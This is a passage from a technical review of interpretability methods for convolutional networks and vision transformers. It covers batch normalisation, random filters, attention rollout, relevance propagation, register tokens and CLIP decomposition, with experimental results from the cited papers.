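The image and the weights are the same everywhere, but after three layers each value indicates how far it is from the nearest edge. A filter with unequal weights could also produce different values on the left and right. Without padding, every layer would output a shorter row of identical numbers.

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) tested whether padding provides position information, using PosENet, a small network trained to predict a fixed spatial pattern, such as a blob in the middle, regardless of what the image shows. By itself and without padding, PosENet extracted hardly any position information. Adding one ring of zeros improved its predictions, and a second ring improved them further. PosENet also did much better with features from an ordinary VGG-16 than with features from one without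 padding.

In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of treating the border and found that position information helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Average pooling discards position less thoroughly than it seems to, because the channels it averages over the grid may already encode where things are. This can't be seen from a filter's weights alone, since the same weights turn a uniform input into a uniform row without padding and an uneven one with it.

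### Training only batch normalisation

With $\gamma$ for a channel's learned scale and $\beta$ for its learned shift, batch normalisation computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained only BatchNorm's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in several ResNets. They froze all the other weights, including the output layer, at their random starting values. $\gamma$ and $\beta$ made up at most 0.64% of the parameters.

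| Network | What they trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, CIFAR-10 | Everything | 93.3% |
| 110 layers, CIFAR-10 | Batch normalisation | 69.5% |
| 866 layers, CIFAR-10 | Batch normalisation | 82% |
| 200 layers, ImageNet | Batch normalisation | 32% (top-5) |
| 200 layers, ImageNet | Output layer | 2.7% (top-5) |
| Best result on ImageNet | Batch normalisation and output layer | 57% (top-5) |

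Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The networks could only rescale and shift random features, so having more features helped. A 14-layer network reached 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Making it 32 times as wide raised its accuracy to 73%, which was still lower than the 866-layer network's.

To test whether any two trainable numbers per channel would do as well as $\gamma$ and $\beta$, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights in each channel instead. Accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower on CIFAR-10 and never exceeded 4% (top-5) on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it took between 8 and 16 such weights per channel to match $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Adjusting whole channels evidently improves accuracy more than making small changes to individual filters.

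Part of that control comes from switching channels off. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the $\gamma$ values were within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% after normal training. Setting these near-zero values to exactly zero did not change the accuracy, so the network was not using those channels.

A quarter of the $\gamma$ values in this network were negative. A negative $\gamma$ flips a channel's sign, so a filter that looks like a detector for bright spots on a dark background responds to dark spots on a bright one. After normal training, about 5% of the values were negative, so anyone interpreting the filters without $\gamma$ would get the sign of those channels wrong.

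The experiment gives a clear counterexample to reading filters alone. An untrained network and one with 82% accuracy can have exactly the same filters. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which are far more accurate and do have trained filters. When Frankle and colleagues trained everything except $\gamma$ and $\beta$, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2 on ImageNet, so trained filters can take over most of what these numbers do. (Batch normalisation can still affect what the filters learn, as its effect on Network Dissection's channel labels suggests.)

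### Random kernels and learned combinations

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, also froze filters at random values, but only those with a spatial pattern. The 1×1 convolutions remained trainable. Let $K_m$ be the frozen filters and $P_{o,m}$ the weights of a 1×1 layer directly after them. Because convolution is linear,

$$\sum_m P_{o,m}\,(K_m * X) = \Big(\sum_m P_{o,m} K_m\Big) * X$$

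where $*$ stands for convolution. The two layers together act as one layer whose filters are learned mixtures of the random ones. For example, the two-pixel kernels (1, 2) and (3, 1) look nothing like an edge detector, but −0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second gives (1, −1), which is one.

The effect of freezing depended on whether the architecture could form such mixtures. On CIFAR-10, MobileNet v2 and the ResNets with 50 and 101 layers, which all have 1×1 layers after their spatial ones, lost between 1.6 and 1.9 points. Smaller ResNets, which lack those 1×1 layers, lost at least 16. On ImageNet, the 18-layer ResNet lost 35 points, while networks with 1×1 layers in that position lost between 3 and 8.

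Activation functions and normalisation usually sit between the spatial and 1×1 layers and interfere with the mixing. To avoid this, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each spatial layer of an 18-layer ResNet with a larger set of filters followed directly by a 1×1 layer. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, with one run per result.

| Spatial filters per output channel | Frozen random filters | Learned filters |
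|---|---|---|
| Original network, no added 1×1 layers | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| 1 | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| 8 | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| 64 | 72.46% | 71.94% |
| 128 | 72.31% | not completed |

With enough mixtures, random filters worked as well as learned ones. On CIFAR-10, the network with random filters did slightly better than the original (91.89% against 91.60%), which Gavrikov and Keuper attribute to less overfitting.

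The spatial pattern of a filter can still matter despite this result. A 3×3 filter over 64 input channels has 576 weights, so 576 independent random filters are enough to build every possible filter of that size. A layer with 64 outputs has that many once it has nine filters per output. The frozen network can then form any such filter, and the 1×1 weights contain what it has learned. The experiment therefore supports reading the combined filters, as the Circuits team did when it multiplied InceptionV1's 1×1 weights into those of the larger filters.

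Gavrikov and Keuper found that freezing random filters reduced accuracy more as kernels grew, and that larger kernels needed more mixtures to close the gap. Learned 9×9 filters vary mostly near the centre and are almost constant further out, but mixtures of random filters vary equally everywhere.

### A classifier that doesn't learn

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, did the reverse and froze the last layer while training everything before it. They gave every class $c$ a fixed random vector $q_c$ of length 1, with the vectors perpendicular to each other. If $x$ is the list of features that reaches the last layer, the class score is

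$$s_c = \alpha\,\frac{q_c \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert} + b_c$$

Only the common scale $\alpha$ and the biases $b_c$ are trainable in the final layer. Because the class vectors are fixed, the earlier layers have to learn features that point toward the correct class's vector.

| Network | Dataset | Learned classifier | Fixed classifier | Share of parameters fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 56 layers | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% | 0.07% |
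| DenseNet, 100 layers | CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% | 4.2% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% | 8.0% |
| DenseNet, 169 layers | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% | 11.8% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% | 52.6% |

Even ShuffleNet, a small network with more than half its parameters in the classifier, lost only half a point. The method also worked with 1,000 classes and 512 or 256 features, too few for all the class vectors to be perpendicular.

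Fixed vectors did worse on language. A language model predicted poorly with random vectors for the words. With fixed vectors from an earlier model that had learned which words are similar, its perplexity was 81.2, compared with 74.1 for fully learned vectors (lower is better). Hoffer and colleagues suspect that perpendicular vectors suit largely unrelated classes but work poorly for closely related ones.

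For image classifiers, this result is a reason to focus on the convolutional part of the network, while the batch normalisation result is a reason not to look only at filters. The two are compatible because Hoffer and colleagues trained all the layers before the classifier, including the batch normalisation and 1×1 layers. Their result therefore supports studying all of those layers, not just the spatial filters. The classifier mattered more in the batch normalisation experiment, where the earlier layers could not adapt to it. Training the output layer as well raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet by 12 to 19 points.

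Both experiments measure whether the rest of a network can learn to compensate for a frozen part, not what that part does after normal training. A fixed classifier still determines which features count as evidence for which class. Swapping its vectors for "dog" and "cat" after training would make the network label dogs as cats and cats as dogs, even with every filter unchanged. The fixed-classifier result also concerns a single linear layer after pooling, so it is weak evidence about AlexNet's three fully connected layers, which hold 96% of that network's weights.

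### Paths through skip connections

With skip connections, the first two blocks of a ResNet, $f_1$ and $f_2$, turn an input $y_0$ into

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) treats a residual network as a collection of paths. Information can pass through each block or around it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. VGG has only one path, which passes through every layer.

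"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" tested the idea in its title by deleting parts of trained networks. Removing any single layer of a 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. In a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, removing one block made no noticeable difference, except that removing a block that shrank the feature maps did modest damage. With ten blocks removed, the error was still only about 20%, but it became severe with 20 removed. The error also rose gradually as more blocks were swapped, even though swapping put some late blocks before early ones.

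Veit and colleagues next asked which paths matter during training. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but gradients shrink with every block. Almost all of the gradient came from paths with 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To check this, the team trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, so that the typical path was about as long as the ones that carried the gradient. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

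The deletion results are solid, but the paths in the formula are less independent than the word "path" suggests. The second block processes the sum $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$ as a whole. If both terms equal 1 and $f_2(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, then $f_2$ outputs 1 for the sum but 0 for either term alone, so neither path can account for the result. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* says that ResNets are not strictly ensembles, and *On residual network depth* (2025) discusses later attempts to make the comparison more mathematically rigorous.

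Skip connections add inputs that the weights between neighbouring layers don't show. They can also make a deletion test misleading, because a block that contributes to the output may look unimportant if the network still performs well enough without it.

### Eight filters that recur

ConvNeXt processes spatial patterns in its depthwise layers and mixes channels in its 1×1 layers, which makes the two easier to study separately. In their 2025 conference paper *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues tested whether the depthwise filters depend on the task. They trained a ConvNeXt on ImageNet's man-made objects, moved its depthwise filters to a new network, froze them, and trained the rest of that network on natural objects. The new network's accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without transfer. Accuracy was 86.2% when they shuffled the filters between layers, and 86.9%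 when they used only the filters from the first three layers and repeated them in the others.

This contradicts a common belief, based on a 2014 experiment by Jason Yosinski and colleagues, that filters become more specialised in deeper layers. For comparison, a 50-layer ResNet kept 92.5% of its accuracy when all 49 of its convolutional layers came from the other half of ImageNet. However, those 49 layers include the 1×1 convolutions, which were trainable in the ConvNeXt. The difference may mean that channel mixing depends more on the task than spatial patterns do. Gavrikov and Keuper's results are also a reason for some caution, since a network that can learn its 1×1 layers may do well with many sets of frozen kernels.

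A stronger test left the other weights of trained networks unchanged. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, collected 7×7 depthwise filters from many trained models and used an autoencoder to reduce them to 50 typical patterns. They then discarded patterns one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss did the least damage, and after a second round of searching kept eight. Finally they replaced every filter $f$ in a network with its closest match of the form

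$$f \approx a\,g + b$$

where $g$ is one of the eight patterns and $a$ and $b$ are two fitted numbers. Each filter thus goes from 49 free numbers to two and a choice among eight patterns. There was no retraining.

| Network | Filters | Original accuracy | Eight selected patterns | Eight random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
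| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 0.96% |

The comparison with random patterns rules out the possibility that $a$ and $b$ alone explain the result. The result is more convincing because HorNet is a different architecture from the one used in the search. But the loss of 3.5 to 6.3 points means that the eight patterns miss something the original filters contributed.

In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) compared the patterns with filters from scale-space theory, a mathematical framework for analysing images at different levels of detail. One pattern blurs, one sharpens, two measure the change in brightness across the centre of the window, and four measure finer changes slightly off centre. A reduced ConvNeXt V2 had almost the same accuracy with idealised versions of these filters as with learned ones.

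These findings support the Circuits team's idea of universality, at least for simple spatial operations in networks with depthwise layers. But if the same few patterns occur in every layer and suit both man-made and natural objects, looking at the kernels won't show which objects a network recognises. The 1×1 layers must contain most of that information. They also contain most of the weights in ConvNeXt, where a block with 768 channels has about 38,000 depthwise weights and 4.7 million 1×1 weights.

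### Normalisation in relevance propagation

Normalisation causes a related problem for layer-wise relevance propagation. Under that method's basic rule for passing a class score back through the network, an input $a_i$ to a layer receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i W_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i a_i W_{ij} + b_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$ and $W_{ij}$ the weight between them. Apart from the share that goes to the bias, the total stays the same from layer to layer. The rule covers linear layers, so normalisation needs separate treatment. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) extended the method to the kind of normalisation used in AlexNet.

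Batch normalisation has a simple solution, because its mean and variance are constants after training. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes merging it with a neighbouring layer. For a layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$, followed by batch normalisation, *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) gives a formula equivalent to

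$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}\,(b - \mu) + \beta$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The merged network computes the same function, but the heatmap can change. Suppose that the inputs to channel A add up to 8, and batch normalisation subtracts 4 and divides by 2. The inputs to channel B add up to 2, and batch normalisation leaves them alone. Both channels output 2, and let both have a relevance of 2. A method that skips batch normalisation passes 2 to the inputs of each channel. After merging, A's inputs contribute 4 and its bias −2, so A's inputs receive 4, twice as much as B's.

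*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) measured how well the sum of all attributions correlates with the class score it is meant to explain, in versions of an 11-layer VGG with and without batch normalisation. The correlation was considerably lower when the attributions passed through batch normalisation layers.

ConvNeXt and vision transformers use layer normalisation instead, which recalculates its mean and standard deviation for every input. *Playing the network backward* explains that this makes a token's normalised features depend on one another and breaks the conservation of relevance. For example, layer normalisation turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1), since the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Small changes to either number leave the result at (−1, 1), so the gradient is zero, and a method that multiplies inputs by gradients assigns no relevance to either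 number.

The usual remedy, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the standard deviation as a constant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that this makes the layer linear. In the example, the second output is now half the difference between the two inputs, so they receive −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the correct value of 1. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) makes a similar approximation by passing relevance through the layer unchanged. *HiLRP* (2026) holds the denominator constant and stops with an error if any layer of this kind still runs unmodified, because an overlooked one would distort the heatmap without warning.

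These corrections also matter for reading weights. Merging batch normalisation into the convolution gives each channel one fixed filter with the right sign and scale. No such filter exists with layer normalisation, because the effective scale changes with the input. Holding the scale constant gives a consistent account of one image but ignores how the scale would change with a different input.

### What an analysis of filters omits

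The table collects the omissions by component. The 1×1 convolutions are convolutional layers in name, but studies of spatial kernels usually leave them out.

| Component | What reading the filters omits | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling before the head | Why the last filters have horizontal bands | *Weight Banding*: removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and a ResNet, but not in VGG-19 |
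| Fully connected head | Which positions can affect the prediction | The masked VGG: the head ignored the bottom nine rows of every feature map |
| Final classifier | Which features count for which class | Frankle and colleagues: training it too added 12 to 19 points over random filters. Hoffer and colleagues: fixing it cost at most 0.5 points when the other layers could adapt |
| Batch normalisation | Which channels are off or reversed | Frankle and colleagues: 82% on CIFAR-10 with random filters |
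| 1×1 convolutions | How spatial patterns combine into useful filters | Gavrikov and Keuper: frozen random filters matched learned ones, given enough combinations |
| Padding | Position information from the image border | *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*: VGG-16's features held much less of it without padding |
| Skip connections | Contributions from much earlier layers | Veit and colleagues: deleting one layer ruined a VGG, but deleting one block hardly affected a ResNet |

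## Explaining a transformer's decision: attention maps, relevance and attention heads

The tools built for convolutional networks rely on feature maps whose cells roughly match places in the image, and on weights that stay the same for every image. In a ResNet, they also rely on a classification head that uses every cell. A vision transformer (ViT) has patch tokens instead of feature maps, the attention weights that mix its tokens change with the image, and its classification head usually uses only the class token.

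### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

Grad-CAM produces a blank heatmap when applied to the last layer of a ViT-Base. That layer outputs 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, which can be reshaped into 768 maps of 14×14, the same format as a convolutional layer's output. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by the average gradient of the class score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that this gradient is zero for every token except the class token, because the classification head uses only that token.

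A small coding mistake produces a misleading map, which is worse than a blank one. If the code averages the gradients over all 197 tokens, the class token alone makes the coefficients non-zero, and Grad-CAM multiplies them into patch tokens that have no effect on the score. This is the same error as in the masked VGG network, except that now every position on the map has no effect on the score, not just the bottom nine rows.

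The best workaround that Chefer and colleagues found was to use the last layer's attention weights as the feature maps. Each of the 12 attention heads has one row of weights for the class token. Removing the class token's weight for itself leaves 196 entries, which form a 14×14 map, so Grad-CAM has 12 channels to combine. Another option is to use the patch tokens as they enter the last block, where they still affect the class token through attention. But the gradient then differs between positions, so averaging it can mislead.

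Swin and the Pyramid Vision Transformer avoid this problem because they have no class token and average their final patch tokens. Applying Grad-CAM to those tokens gives each position's direct contribution to the score, as it does on a ResNet.

### Attention rollout

The attention weights themselves are an obvious but flawed alternative. They show how much of each token goes into the class token, but by the last layer every token is already a mixture. A large weight on patch 50 means that the class token took a lot from token 50, which may by then contain mostly information from other tokens.

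Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace these mixtures back to the input. Let $\bar A^{(l)}$ be the attention weights of layer $l$, averaged over its attention heads, and $I$ the identity matrix, which stands for the skip connection. Rollout computes

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12\,\bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

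Row $i$ of $R$ gives each input token's share of output $i$. The heatmap is the row for the class token, reshaped to the patch grid.

Two tokens and two layers are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the attention weights are

$$\bar A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity and multiplying gives

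$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.725 & 0.275 \\ 0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first output gets 72.5% from the first token, since 0.75·0.9 + 0.25·0.2 = 0.725. The last layer's raw attention weights would have given an even split.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the method only on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, blanked out one word at a time, and compared the effect with the attention scores. In the last layer the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pretrained model for movie reviews, where they compared the scores with gradients, it was only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions. (They also proposed attention flow,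 which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow. It did about as well or slightly better, but the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.)

Three omissions matter most for images:

- Rollout ignores the value vectors. If the first token's value vector in the second layer were zero, attention would carry nothing from that token, and rollout would still report 72.5%.
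- It ignores the MLPs, which hold most of the weights in a standard ViT.
- It never uses the class scores. A photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat", and evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it.

The equal split between attention and the skip connection is also a convention. In a real block, one term can be much larger than the other.

Recent papers that use rollout tend to make more modest claims about it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the matrix $R$ as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the tokens change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) keeps rollout for ViTs because it stays close to how the network routes information, but notes that it isn't specific to a class. *GMAR* (2025) replaces the plain average over attention heads with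 a gradient-weighted one.

### Relevance that depends on the class

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a class score, so unlike rollout, it can produce a different map for each class. Chefer and colleagues had to solve two problems to make it work on a ViT.

First, attention multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weights and the value vectors. If the product is 2·3 = 6 and has a relevance of 1, the usual rule for propagating relevance gives each factor its value times its derivative, divided by the output, which is 2·3/6 = 1 for both. The total relevance is now 2, and it would double again in the next layer.

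Skip connections cause the other problem. If the two branches contribute 100 and −99, their sum is 1, and the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 100 for one branch and −99 for the other. The total is right, but values this large soon become unstable.

Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance of both inputs in proportion to their absolute totals. The two factors now get ½ each, and the two branches get 100/199 and 99/199. This restores the total and keeps the numbers small, but the branch that lowered the output by 99 gets almost half of the positive relevance.

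They then combine the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of block $b$'s attention weights with the gradient of the class score:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\!\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar A^{(B)}\cdots \bar A^{(1)}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative values to zero, and the mean is over attention heads. The product has the same form as rollout but uses class-specific relevance instead of raw attention.

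The team ran deletion tests on a ViT-Base. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, first in order of relevance and then in reverse order, and measured the model's accuracy. The last column compares each heatmap with the outline of the object.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|
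| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0% |
| Relevance of the last attention layer only | 19.6 | 50.5 | 57.9% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4% |
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4% |
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8% |
| Standard relevance propagation to the pixels | 41.9 | 43.5 | 32.9% |

The new method scores best in every column, but it leads rollout by only 3 points and 1 point in the two masking tests. Rollout probably does this well because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that ignores the class still covers the right region. Ignoring the class is a weakness when an image has two objects. Only Grad-CAM and the new method gave different maps for the two classes, and Grad-CAM's were poor. Masking tests and overlap with the object have the same weaknesses here as they do for convolutional heatmaps.

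An ablation suggests that multiplying relevance by gradients matters more than tracing both through all the layers. When Chefer and colleagues used only the last attention layer, the three scores fell slightly, to 18.0, 52.4 and 59.9%, but were still better than those of Grad-CAM or raw attention on the same layer.

In 2021 the same team published a second method, now usually called TransMM, which weights the attention maps directly by their gradients. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* describes it as an extension to models that combine two kinds of input, such as images and text. It has become a common baseline for ViTs.

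Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, a master's thesis, adds sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to TransMM. For every patch, the method takes the features that an SAE finds in the residual stream and multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient for the class. A patch whose active features push the class score up gets a high score, and this score adjusts the attention maps before TransMM combines them. Šula tested it on chest X-rays, endoscopy pictures and natural images, with two ViTs and three measures of faithfulness:

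| Measure | Improvement over TransMM |
|---|---|
| SaCo | 10.5% to 34.8% |
| Faithfulness correlation | 9.7% to 43.0% |
| Pixel flipping | 1.8% to 10.8% |

All three improvements were statistically significant on one dataset, and two of the three on each of the others. Neither the activations nor the gradients helped enough alone. The consistent gains are encouraging, but the percentages are relative, so a large one may reflect a low starting score. The smallest gains came on pixel flipping, the measure most like the masking tests above. The method also needs a trained SAE for each network, so the heatmap depends on that SAE's quality.

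Another line of work repairs relevance propagation itself and does without the product of attention matrices. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early versions for transformers applied their rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the MLPs. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, has rules for the whole network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of it that needs a single backward pass:

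$$R(x) = x \odot \tilde\nabla_x z$$

where $z$ is the class score. $\tilde\nabla$ is a gradient with altered rules at the activation functions, attention layers and normalisation layers. Treating layer normalisation's standard deviation as a constant is an alteration of this kind.

Writing such rules for every new architecture is laborious and easy to get wrong. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) therefore proposes DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software records during a forward pass. It starts at the output and processes each operation once relevance has arrived from every operation that used its result. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) addresses a different gap, the relevance that belongs to a token's position rather than its content.

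### State-space models

Some newer vision networks have no attention weights to display. State-space models such as Mamba process the patches as a sequence and keep a running summary, the state. With one number per patch, a layer computes

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the current patch, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. Substituting the first equation into itself gives

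$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} c_t\,\big(a_{s+1}\cdots a_t\big)\,b_s\,x_s$$

Each output is thus a weighted sum of the patches so far. If every $a$ is 0.5 and every $b$ and $c$ is 1, the third output is $x_3 + 0.5x_2 + 0.25x_1$. These weights act as an attention matrix, and in Mamba they change with the image, as attention weights do. Ameen Ali, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf pointed this out in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) and adapted rollout and gradient-based relevance to these matrices.

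The analogy is imperfect because the weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, and therefore aren't shares of a total. Each channel also has its own matrix, so averaging the matrices discards more information than averaging 12 attention heads does. A single scan lets a patch influence only later patches, which is why vision versions usually scan in more than one direction. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout becomes biased toward early tokens in a transformer that can't look ahead, so rollout on a one-way scan needs similar care.

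### Tokens that stop representing their patch

Every heatmap so far relies on each patch token mainly representing its patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that a few tokens in many large ViTs do not do this. They noticed bright specks in the attention maps of DINOv2, a ViT trained on images without labels. The specks often lay on plain background, and their tokens had a norm (vector length) about ten times that of the others. These outliers made up 2.37% of tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, after a third of the training, and in patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

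The team trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what these outliers contain.

| What the classifier predicts | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | not given |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm token contains little information about its position and was worse than other tokens for reconstructing its patch's pixels. But one such token from a patch of sky can be used to identify the aircraft almost as well as the class token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses tokens with redundant content to store information about the whole image.

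So when an attention map is enlarged to fit the image, a bright speck over a patch of sky doesn't show that the sky was the evidence. The map can still be an accurate record of the attention weights, since the class token may really take a lot from that token.

Darcet and colleagues gave the network separate storage by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the output. This removed the outliers from the patch tokens. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, though the team used four. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch tokens, improved much more. Its score on one dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2, and from 11.7 to 27.1 with a ViT trained on labels. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the score fell from 38.8 to 37.1, so cleaner maps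 don't guarantee better object discovery.

Registers of this kind require training the network again. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the outliers and found a way to avoid this retraining. In an OpenCLIP ViT-Base, the outliers appear right after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active on them. The team copied these neurons' highest activation to a patch of their choice and set it to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the class token's attention. The team could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. Because an experimenter can move a highlight this way, it is poor evidence about what the picture shows at that spot.

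Moving the outliers into an extra token outside the image works much like a trained register. In DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%, and the segmentation score rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers. Switching the neurons off instead lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs the stored information or at least its effect on attention.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments on more models and confirmed some of the claims. In the largest DINOv2, outliers were about 2.5 times as likely as normal patches to lie in areas with little information. Model size alone doesn't explain the outliers, since a small OpenCLIP model had roughly as many outliers as a much larger one, or more, while the base-sized DINOv2 had none. DINOv2-Large also had strong specks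 in its attention maps where the norms were unremarkable, so checking the norms alone doesn't show that an attention map is clean.

### CLIP as a convolutional network and as a transformer

CLIP allows a comparison that ImageNet classifiers don't, because OpenAI trained both convolutional and transformer versions of its image network to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues, several of them from the Circuits team, examined the convolutional version one channel at a time. They found channels in the late layers that respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. The best known responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and pictures of Spider-Man.

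As a side effect of such channels, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the team stuck a paper label saying "iPod" on it. These typographic attacks also work on the transformer version, and Jiang and colleagues used high-norm tokens to defend against them. They moved these outliers onto the patches with the text, which erased the local content there, and report a 43% improvement in robustness.

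For the transformer version, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the residual stream instead of single channels. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) writes the final class token as the sum

$$z = z_0 + \sum_{l} m_l + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{t} c_{l,h,t}$$

where $z_0$ is the starting vector, $m_l$ the contribution of the MLP in layer $l$, and $c_{l,h,t}$ what attention head $h$ in layer $l$ took from token $t$. The last few attention layers contribute most of the direct effect.

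CLIP compares an image with a text by taking the dot product of their vectors, so writing the image vector as a sum of terms from individual tokens and attention heads also splits the match score into those terms. Adding up the terms for one token position or one head shows how much it contributed to the match with "a photo of a dog". Like class activation mapping, this splits the score exactly. It also shares that method's weakness, because a late token already contains information from other patches and may even be one of the high-norm tokens.

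To describe an attention head, Gandelsman and colleagues recorded its output on many images and searched for a short list of texts that accounts for the variation in that output. Some lists give the head a clear role. One consists of places, such as New England and Saudi Arabia, and another includes "Image with a pair of subjects" and "Image with five subjects". Other lists are harder to sum up, such as one that contains a bowl, a bottle, a laptop and "Nostalgic pathways".

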